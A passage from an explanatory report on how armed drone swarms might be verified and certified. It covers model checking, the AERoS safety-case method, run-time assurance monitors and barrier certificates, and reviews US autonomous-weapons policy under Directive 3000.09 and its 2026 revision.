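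Counting also takes far more computation once position matters. In the earlier example, fifty drones in five modes had 316,251 possible sets of counts. Dividing their area into ten zones and counting the drones in each mode in each zone raises that number to about 5 × 10²⁸. A rate equation is still easy to use, since it needs only fifty boxes instead of five, but an exhaustive check is impractical without further simplification. This is a difficulty for armed swarms because many rules of engagement concern particular places.

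In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues tracked each robot's position. They studied a simple rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks which others are in range. If too few neighbours respond, it turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself. They set out to check whether a robot that loses contact always regains it eventually. A commander would want to know something similar about a swarm that has to share a count of its strikes.

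Dixon and colleagues modelled the robots on a small grid that wraps round at the edges. Three robots on a five-by-five grid, each facing one of four directions, have 883,200 possible arrangements, and ten robots have about 10¹⁹, so at first they could check only small swarms on small grids. When a check fails, a person has to study the counterexample and decide whether the robots' algorithm is wrong or the grid is too crude a model of the world, then correct whichever is at fault and check again.

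Model checkers can handle faults too. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano modelled food-gathering robots that sometimes drop what they are carrying, and calculated the chance that the swarm would bring home at least two items within a set number of steps. More frequent faults lowered that chance, but even quite unreliable robots could be very likely to succeed given enough time. The result holds for a swarm of any size. No procedure can answer such questions in every case, and Lomuscio and Pirovano's may never finish on some swarms, but here it built a model of two million states in under seven minutes and checked it in about five seconds.

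The percentages are the highest chance of success under any order in which the robots might act. A certification authority would want the highest chance of failure, which the same method can calculate. More seriously, the method allows at most one fault per time step. That assumption fits wear and tear but not jamming, which can cut fifty radio links at once.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) analysed flying vehicles whose search method imitates foraging ants. In all of these studies, the proof applies only to the model, so checking will not find a behaviour that the real drones have but the model lacks.

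### AERoS

Models and proofs become useful to a certification authority when they support specific safety claims. The most developed method for organising them is AERoS (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms), which Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted from guidance on machine learning. The team included swarm designer Sabine Hauert and verification specialist Kerstin Eder, both at the University of Bristol.

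They argue that existing standards miss hazards that arise from the group's behaviour. Most standards assume a sequence called the V-model, in which engineers write requirements, design the system, build it and test it before deployment. This works well when engineers can trace each requirement to a part that fulfils it. A swarm may have to keep exits clear, but no single part of a robot can fulfil that requirement, because it depends on how the robots interact with one another and with the crowd. International standards for service and industrial robots cover the safety of individual robots, so a group of robots could each meet them in full and still block a door together.

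AERoS has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards for the group as a whole, including how one robot's failure can spread to its neighbours.
2. **Safety requirements.** Turn the hazards into numerical limits, then test the limits through expert review and simulation.
3. **Data.** Specify what each robot can sense and hear, which surroundings and faults the tests must include, and how to measure success.
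4. **Behaviour design.** Write or evolve rules for the individual robots and test whether the group behaviour they produce is good enough.
5. **Verification.** Check each safety requirement with a suitable method. Model checking suits limits on how long robots stand still, while a damaged wheel is easier to study in a simulator or on a real robot.
6. **Deployment.** Put the software on the real system, log where its behaviour differs from the tests, and test again with a means of shutting down the whole swarm.

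Each stage ends with a written argument and its evidence, and the six arguments together form the safety case. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

Abeywickrama and colleagues use a civilian example, a cloakroom where small robots carry boxes of coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They wrote requirements for normal operation and for two kinds of failure: a complete loss of communication in 10 per cent of the robots, and motor faults affecting half the wheels in 50 per cent of them. The permitted increases are the same for both kinds of failure.

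| What engineers measure | Limit without faults | Permitted increase with either fault |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at more than 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than 1 a day | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Robots standing still outside the delivery area | Fewer than 10 per cent of the swarm | Less than 10 per cent |
| Times a robot comes within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds | Less than 10 per cent |

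A test can refute these claims about the group, unlike a promise that the swarm will be "robust". But the numbers are hard to choose. If the swarm normally has just under one serious collision a day, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent means less than one extra collision in nearly three years, which nobody could confirm in a few days of trials. Another requirement, fewer than two such collisions in a day of faulty operation, is much easier to test.

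An assessment of an armed swarm would need to consider different faults. One robot in ten losing communication resembles a batch of radios failing, whereas a jammer may cut off every drone in an area. The method lets an applicant write a requirement for a total loss of communication over five kilometres, but the applicant would have to justify that distance when an enemy could buy a more powerful jammer.

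The cloakroom requirement that robots operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them cannot be applied in a war zone. Civilians there will not be carrying such devices, so an armed swarm would have to find them with its own sensors. This was also the only requirement in its table that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not test in simulation.

Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet taken an example through the entire process. They also left out robots that individually learn and change their behaviour, although they suggest designers could add the original machine-learning guidance for those.

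### Evidence in layers

No single method covers everything, so this group of engineers combines several. The 2024 cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues has four layers. The first is a counting model like Konur's, with collision avoidance added. The second is a simple simulator that ran 1,000 trials, the third is a physics simulator with friction and sensor noise that ran ten, and the fourth is five trials with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The later layers are more detailed but take more resources to run, and they have fewer trials. Engineers can therefore search widely for problems with the earlier layers and use the later ones to check whether those problems are real. In all four layers, the robots broke the fire-exit rule.

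Agreement between layers is stronger evidence when the layers are independent. These layers are partly connected, because Abeywickrama and colleagues supplied the counting model with data from the two simulators, and the physics simulator runs the same code as the real robots. They chose this design so that engineers could trace a result from one layer to the next. But if both simulators have the wrong radio range, the counting model will contain the same error and appear to confirm it. Only trials with the real robots can expose the error, but these are the fewest in number and, for an armed swarm under jamming, the most difficult to run.

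Even so, layered evidence is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody can verify a swarm. It makes explicit the claim about the group, the conditions it applies to and the source of the numbers. Someone who doubts the result can then challenge a particular rate or trial instead of arguing about emergence.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Winfield and colleagues extend this work from safety to ethics and law. They want engineers and affected groups to assess the risks of each robot and of the swarm separately, from the first proposal until the swarm is retired. They also ask whether a hostile actor could subvert the swarm's emergent behaviour, a risk the cloakroom requirements don't cover. They knew of no commercial swarm in real-world use, so there was no known operating record to compare the forecasts with.

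The tools are improving too. In August 2025 Abeywickrama released software, listed in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), that turns PRISM results into safety-case arguments. The software saves work and makes the argument easier to update when the model changes, but it can't make the model more accurate.

Abeywickrama and colleagues would like to try wildfire monitoring as their next case. The University of Bristol describes a firefighting project in which its researchers and a team from Sheffield worked with the drone maker Windracers. A complete AERoS safety case for aircraft like these would be much better evidence in this dispute than one for a cloakroom, because it would cover wind, distance and patchy radio links.

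*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a way to check a military surveillance swarm during its mission. Software compares the drones' behaviour with formal rules, combines the results for the whole swarm and keeps them as evidence that auditors can examine later. This partly makes up for weak forecasts, because someone can find out during the flight that the swarm has left the conditions for which it was approved. The method of combining results has not yet been proved sound, and larger physical tests are still to come.

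The closest match to a certification case for drones is *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026). Giacomossi and colleagues apply civil aviation's safety process to an unarmed search-and-rescue swarm, and set a maximum probability per flight hour for hazards such as a collision between several drones or someone taking control of the swarm. The design is only on paper, with no hardware or flight tests. They treat the coordination software as untrusted. Rather than predict what it will do, they put a separate monitor on each drone to stop the software's mistakes from causing a crash.

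## The view that limits built into each drone can stand in for prediction

Giacomossi and colleagues' design for a search-and-rescue swarm points to a third view. On this view, an authority can approve a swarm without predicting which way it will turn, if a monitor on each drone reliably keeps it inside its airspace and away from other drones.

Supporters of this view argue that some rules hold for the group whenever they hold for every drone, and that enforcing those rules does not require a forecast. They can still accept that checking every drone does not check everything the group might do. The engineering comes mainly from aviation and laboratory robotics, so applying it to armed swarms is an extrapolation, as it was for the macroscopic models.

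### A monitor that can take over

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces its subject with this rescue. The software only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, which it did without a model of the pilot or a forecast that the pilot would faint.

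A run-time assurance system has a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The main controller can be a person, a neural network or a swarm algorithm, and nobody has to verify it to the usual standard. It proposes a command many times a second, and the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone within its limits after that command. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a common version called Simplex, in which engineers build the backup with conservative, well-understood methods. The switch activates the backup when the drone reaches the edge of the region from which the backup can always recover.

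That edge lies well inside the limit. Hobbs's group gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The right backup also depends on the aircraft. A quadcopter can stop and hover, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving and may fly in a circle.

This approach appeals to certification authorities because they can concentrate on the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the main controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying these two parts gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change the main controller. This would suit swarm developers, who adjust their algorithms by trial and error. The approach could also cover drones that learn in flight, which AERoS leaves out. In the trade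 press, Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025) similarly says that if a drone's AI is not deterministic, its autopilot must be able to bypass the computer running the AI.

Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) show why in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They trained a controller with a standard reinforcement-learning method while a safety filter corrected its unsafe commands. When they removed the filter, the controller crashed in 98 per cent of episodes. Because the filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe commands, the controller had not learned to avoid them.

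### Barrier certificates

Switching to a backup is abrupt. Borrmann, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior*, applied a gentler method to swarms. A barrier certificate starts with a function, h, which software calculates from the drones' positions and speeds. It is zero or positive when they are safe and negative when they are not. The second part is a condition on how fast h may fall. In its simplest form:

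rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. A system that starts safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe.

For a drone near a border, h can be its distance from the line in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach the line at up to 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres away, 5 metres per second at 10 metres, and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. The rule does not limit how fast the drone flies along the line or away from it.

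The filter passes on any command from the swarm algorithm that meets the condition and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a set of shared laboratory robots that outside researchers can program remotely, with barrier certificates to prevent collisions. In one test, ten robots swapped places. The robots stay apart even if a researcher's program would have driven them into each other, which illustrates the argument for built-in limits on a small scale. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions on a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 research jet.

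### How much room two drones need

The border example assumed a drone that can change speed instantly. Real drones need room to brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, extended the 2015 work and derived the room that two robots need beyond their minimum separation:

extra distance = closing speed² / (2 × combined braking)

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 metres per second each, so they close at 20 metres per second. Each can brake at 5 metres per second squared, giving a combined deceleration of 10, so they need 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 metres to stop. To keep a minimum separation of 10 metres, they have to start braking when they are 30 metres apart. If their data are half a second old, they close another 10 metres before they react, so they have to allow 40 metres.

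Doubling the closing speed quadruples the braking distance to 80 metres, and the same delay adds another 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a barrier function:

h = √(2 × combined braking × distance beyond the minimum) − closing speed

This h is how much faster the drones could be closing and still stop in time. At 45 metres beyond the minimum, the square root is 30, so h is 10 metres per second. At 20 metres, h is zero and both drones need to brake as hard as they can. A filter with α = 0.5 would start to slow them at about 52 metres, gently at first.

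The calculation relies on both drones braking. If one keeps coming, because its filter has failed or it belongs to the enemy, the combined braking is only 5 and the distance doubles to 40 metres. The other drone then has to stop and back away.

Reaction delay can add more to a drone's stopping distance than braking does. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, simulated drones that fly at 8 metres per second, brake at 6 metres per second squared and react one second late. Two of these drones approaching head-on need nearly 27 metres between them to stop, and they cover 16 of those metres before either starts to brake.

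A central computer would have to check every pair of robots, which means 4,950 pairs for a hundred robots. In Wang and colleagues' decentralised version, each robot considers only nearby robots and takes a share of the braking proportional to how hard it can brake. In a simulation of a hundred robots, each robot needed about 8 milliseconds per update, compared with 238 milliseconds for a central computer that also ignored distant pairs. But the decentralised robots had to start avoiding one another earlier and took longer to get through a crowd.

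### Limits that add up and limits that don't

If each of fifty drones stays west of a river, the swarm stays west of the river. This is true whatever formation they fly in and whether or not their radios work. Other limits don't carry over from the drones to the swarm:

| Limit | What a drone has to measure | Does it hold for the swarm if each drone checks only itself and its neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
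| Stay above 100 metres | Its own height | Yes |
| Stay inside a boundary | Its own position | Yes |
| Keep 10 metres apart | The position and speed of nearby drones | Yes |
| No more than ten drones over a village | How many are already there | No |
| Stay in radio contact as one group | Which drones can reach which, across the swarm | No |
| No more than two attacks in total | Attacks by all the others | No |

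A geographic boundary needs a margin. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and half a second of delay adds 7.5 metres. Allowing for a possible position error of 10 metres, the filter has to act when the measured distance to the boundary is still 40 metres. A fixed-wing drone needs far more room because it has to turn. At 30 metres per second and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of 180 metres.

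With such a boundary, the patrol swarm in the earlier example would stop short of the border instead of retreating across it as another swarm followed. Its developer wouldn't have to know anything about the other swarm's software. This is the best argument for the view, because an enemy swarm's behaviour is about the hardest thing to forecast.

Designers can sometimes split a group limit into individual ones. For example, they could allow ten particular drones to fly over the village and bar the rest. This works without radio links, but if the enemy shoots down six of the ten, the other forty drones can't replace them.

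Other researchers want to keep the group limit and derive each drone's rule from it. Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, treat a very large swarm as a distribution over an area and set limits on that distribution. They identify conditions under which drones can meet such limits using only information from others within radio range. So far they have shown this in simulation. The match between the group limit and the individual rules is derived for large swarms and may be poor for twenty drones. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applied a filter to real quadcopters to keep them connected as a group, but one ground computer did the calculations for all of them.

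Even when limits on each drone add up to a limit on the whole swarm, they guarantee it only if none of them fails. Suppose each drone's boundary filter has a 99.9 per cent chance of working throughout a mission and the filters fail independently. The chance that all the drones stay inside the boundary is then about 95 per cent for a swarm of fifty and 61 per cent for a swarm of five hundred.

A filter can also enforce only what a drone can measure. Distance from a line is easy to turn into a function, but "do not attack civilians" is not, so a drone that stays in its area can still attack the wrong target there. Nor do these limits make the swarm do its job, since a swarm that never takes off complies with all of them. A commander who wants to know whether the valley will be searched still needs a forecast.

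### When the measurements are wrong

A filter relies on the position reported by the drone's sensors. If an enemy falsifies the satellite signal so that every drone calculates its position 500 metres too far west, the filters will work as designed and still let the whole swarm fly 500 metres past an eastern boundary. The false signal is a common-cause failure, so the calculation that assumes filters fail independently doesn't apply.

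One partial remedy is for drones to keep apart using cameras or radar, which don't depend on satellites. Another is a monitor that compares the satellite position with the drone's own motion sensors and starts the backup if the two disagree. But the backup may also need a position, as a drone does to hover in place, and landing an armed drone creates another danger. A wider margin covers ordinary error, but an enemy can cause an error larger than the margin.

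As with model checking, the proofs apply only to the model. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can include a stated amount of uncertainty in the model, but *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (Vega, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) warns that theoretical guarantees for swarms may not always hold for real robots.

Even with built-in limits, engineers still have to predict how hard a drone can brake in wind, how old its data will be and how wrong its position might be. These are mostly facts about one or two drones, and a test team can measure them far more easily than the behaviour of fifty, except for anything the enemy controls.

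### Too many limits at once

A drone may have no command that satisfies all its limits, for example when it has the border behind it, a neighbour on each side and an unidentified aircraft approaching from the front. Wang and colleagues design a stricter version of the function h so that stopping is always safe, and a robot that can't find an acceptable command brakes to a halt. The stricter function leaves the robots less freedom the rest of the time.

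Robots that stop safely may stay stopped. Wang and colleagues call a robot deadlocked if it stands still although its main controller commands it to move. Their remedy is to have every stuck robot shift its course in the same direction, so that the group rotates and the robots get past one another. This resolves two of the three kinds of deadlock. In the third, a robot has no safe move and has to wait. In a laboratory the wait only causes delay, but a cluster of drones hovering over a battlefield is an easy target.

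Fixed-wing drones can't stop in mid-air. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of three air taxis that also have to keep moving. Each pair, considered alone, could have avoided a collision, but when all three met, they came closer than the safe distance even though all of them were trying to stay apart. Engineers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding all the leaky corners means analysing the aircraft in threes, fours and so on, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

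Choi and colleagues therefore trained the aircraft to avoid getting close to two others at the same time. In simulations with eight quadcopters, near-collisions occurred in 8.8 per cent of the data with an older barrier method and in none of it with theirs. Their formal guarantee still covers only pairs of aircraft. When more than two are involved, safety depends on how well the trained aircraft spread out, which is group behaviour that, on this view, nobody should need to predict.

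### How avoidance changes the group

*The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* (Taylor and Nowzari, 2019), which builds on the pair's earlier work with Luzzi, examines what happens when engineers add collision avoidance to an existing swarm algorithm. Taylor and Nowzari simulated twenty robots that each kept to a set speed and steered towards where the others had been 2.5 seconds before. When the robots could pass through one another, they formed a ring, though some could circle in the opposite direction to the rest.

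Taylor and Nowzari then gave the robots a physical size, made collisions destructive and tried four methods of avoiding them. With barrier certificates, most of the swarm locked together in a clump when the robots were too large. Another method kept the robots moving, but they formed an unplanned flock. With the two simpler methods, robots crashed if the designer set the level of caution too low and scattered aimlessly if it was too high.

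Better tuning helped but didn't solve the problem. Taylor and Nowzari tested each method with 25 robot sizes, 25 sensing ranges and 100 levels of caution, running each combination 50 times, for a total of about three million runs per method. Larger robots made worse rings even at the best setting. With barrier certificates, the quality of the ring rose and fell several times as caution increased, so a designer couldn't find the best setting by adjusting caution in one direction. Taylor and Nowzari recommend designing the avoidance and the group behaviour together.

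The researchers chose a demanding case, in which robots often meet head-on. They expect collisions to matter much less for a swarm that spreads out to cover an area. Supporters of built-in limits can also reply that they promised only that the robots wouldn't collide, not that they would form a ring. That is a fair reply about safety, but it means a forecast made without the filters no longer applies once engineers add them.

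The group's behaviour also affects how well the limit works. Some filters include slack, which lets them break a limit slightly, at a penalty, when no command satisfies every constraint. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) counted contacts between tiny ground robots that used a filter of this kind. With a hundred robots and the same controller, gathering at a light produced 103 times as many contacts as orbiting. With ten robots, neither task produced any contacts, but there were 25 when the robots had no light to respond to. To estimate how often this filter would fail, an authority would need to know how large the swarm was and what it was going to do.

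### Flight tests

The flight tests of 2025 and 2026 used very small teams. Choi and colleagues flew three Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters, through two shared waypoints and on to their landing places in 12.95 seconds. When they repeated the flight with a controller trained without the safety filter, it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing through and that drone had to go round again. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) reports five flights of three Crazyflies through a narrow gate without a collision, but the drones flew as a leader and followers, so they were not a decentralised swarm.

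The conditions were also favourable. Choi and colleagues tracked the drones' positions with a motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the room. One laptop ran a separate controller for each drone and sent the commands by radio. They did not examine the effect of limited radio range. The proof in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* assumes that messages arrive instantly. The setup in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) is closer to what a swarm would need, because the filter ran on the drone's own computer. That drone avoided the obstacles on all three flights, but it flew alone and also relied on motion capture.

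Gadipudi and colleagues instead flew up to five Crazyflies with no filter on board. During training, they taught the drones' controller to imitate a central filter, including in artificially generated near-collisions. In simulation, controllers that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. One trained with three robots could also control twenty, but it stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

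This saves computing power but gives up the small, separately verified monitor that made run-time assurance attractive to an authority. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of collision, but their proof assumes that the training examples adequately cover the situations the drones will meet, which is hard to establish under jamming or attack.

In the largest outdoor test, an older one that Balázs and colleagues described in 2023, Vásárhelyi's group flew 100 quadcopters. Each drone steered to its own destinations using satellite positioning, radio messages from its neighbours and an on-board computer. The drones flew at 6 metres per second in two layers, within a circle 125 metres in radius. Their avoidance rules combine route planning with close-range repulsion and are not a formal barrier filter.

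Balázs and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee zero risk outdoors, because random disturbances are always present. They suggest choosing a density of drones at which the risk is tolerable. In their simulations at constant density, increasing the number of drones 50-fold, from 100 to 5,000, produced about 270 times as many dangerously close approaches. An authority that approved the avoidance rules on evidence from 100 drones would therefore need a new forecast before allowing 5,000.

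## The view that existing weapons reviews and command responsibility are enough

Armed forces already approve weapons whose exact effects nobody can predict, and some officials see no reason to treat a swarm differently. They think a state should review the swarm, test it, train the people who use it and hold the commander responsible for launching it. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does with artillery fire, and in their view armed forces should accept it.

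Few people make this case for decentralised swarms in particular. Most of the arguments come from officials talking about autonomous weapons in general, such as the Russian delegate in Geneva who maintained that existing law already covers them. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes a US defence official as saying that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the current US policy at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he would also like Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law, so he holds only part of the view.

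### Shells, mines and radar hunters

Suppose 95 per cent of a gun's shells land within 150 metres of the aim point. A battery that fires forty shells can expect about two to land outside that circle. The commander can't know which two, but can choose an aim point farther from a clinic. Nobody thinks this uncertainty makes artillery unlawful.

Gunners can accept uncertainty about where a shell will land because test firings have measured it. A swarm's spread can depend on how its drones react to each other and to enemy jamming, whereas an ordinary shell doesn't change course in response to other shells or jamming. The comparison therefore supports the case for a swarm only after someone has measured how far it strays under jamming, and critics say that evidence is missing.

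Mines are a worse precedent for this view. An anti-personnel mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, so states didn't rely on ordinary weapons reviews alone. A 1997 treaty bans these mines for its member states.

The Israeli Harpy drone, a closer precedent, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, which would mean armed forces have had such weapons for more than thirty years. But the Harpy's record covers only single drones attacking one type of target, so it isn't evidence of how fifty drones would affect one another.

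### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, puts most of this view into practice. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber weapons, mines or unguided munitions.

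The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Designs have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe how US forces have behaved but isn't in the text.

The directive's testing rules are stricter than critics of the existing system sometimes acknowledge. Tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon also has to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. The directive lists jamming, false signals and degraded communications as causes of failure, so testing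 only in clear radio conditions would not be enough.

For swarms, the directive's most important requirement is that testing include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". An official could use that phrase to demand evidence about the group, but a few simulations would probably also satisfy it, because the directive never explains what the analysis should contain or how much confidence is sufficient. The glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not reducing them as far as possible. The policy therefore accepts some residual uncertainty but sets no numerical limit on it.

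### The senior review and the ways around it

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
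| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that people can exercise it and follow rules of engagement |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the system in those conditions |
| Unintended behaviour | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct it |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

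The legal review is the American counterpart of an Article 36 review. US policy requires it, although the United States never joined the 1977 protocol that contains Article 36.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, but they still need testing and a legal review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people. A swarm that intercepts incoming drones over an airfield could qualify.

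Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, but a swarm may not stay semi-autonomous throughout an attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. A particular formation counts as a specific target group, so the operator has selected the target and the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres per hour, each could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its old position, a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If the swarm searches that area for tanks, it is arguably selecting targets itself. Under the directive, a type of tank is not a specific target group, but there is no rule for when a scattered formation stops being one.

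A weapon's category also depends on how its owner intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets and coordinate as a group, Just Security reports, and the company has marketed them for use with an operator who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. The same aircraft could therefore be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes needs the senior review, and commanders need approval before switching an exempt weapon to a use that requires that review.

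In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The Pentagon must still test the weapon and examine its legality, but no senior official has to confirm that it has done so. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give its reasons, the weapon involved and the expected duration. This requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

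### One weapon system or fifty?

Directive 3000.09 never uses the word "swarm" and has no rules specifically for groups of weapons. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined one as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need. Fifty drones that depend on one another fit that definition. Officials could therefore review the whole swarm as one system, but the directive does not require them to. They could instead approve a single drone and let a unit fly fifty together.

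The choice greatly affects testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can order extra tests for each new "operating state" that a change creates. That is manageable for a single drone with five modes. But a swarm of fifty such drones has hundreds of thousands of states, even if a state is defined only by how many drones are in each mode.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but the list doesn't include the number of drones. A swarm approved at fifty drones could grow to five hundred, with the same software and mission, without clearly triggering another review. This gap matters because, in the simulations by Balázs and colleagues, dangerously close approaches increased faster than the number of drones. The armed services do have to watch for design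 changes that call for more testing, and a careful official would treat a tenfold increase as such a change.

A mixed swarm raises a further problem because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. If unarmed scouts find the targets and armed drones attack them, a review of the armed drones alone would miss the scouts. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. For a decentralised swarm, this would bring the coordination software under review wherever it runs.

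### Reviews in practice

Outsiders can't tell whether any swarm has passed the senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since test results would show an enemy which kind of jamming works, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claim that existing reviews are enough. The review is also not meant to rule out whole classes of weapon. When the current version of the directive appeared in 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

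The offices behind the reviews are short of people and money. Weapons that use AI have to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office running the programme had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The operational test office, which judges whether major weapons have met the testing standard, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds (Xiaodon Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Even if the written procedure is adequate, these offices might not be able to carry it out for a large swarm.

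### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to speed up the use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to apply rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It leaves the Pentagon to decide when a test is an unnecessary barrier.

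The memorandum defines "robustness" as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which could help anyone who wants swarms tested under stress. It also calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI to be ready within 120 days. Its passage on commanders' accountability is less relevant than it sounds, because the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not attacks.

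A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the 90-day deadline raised serious doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks (Gallego, 2026). He feared that a rushed revision would weaken reviews and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident, which gives adversaries a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This danger is greater for swarms, which Gallego's letter doesn't mention, because a trick that fools one drone may fool every drone with the same software. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, but had received no answers when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

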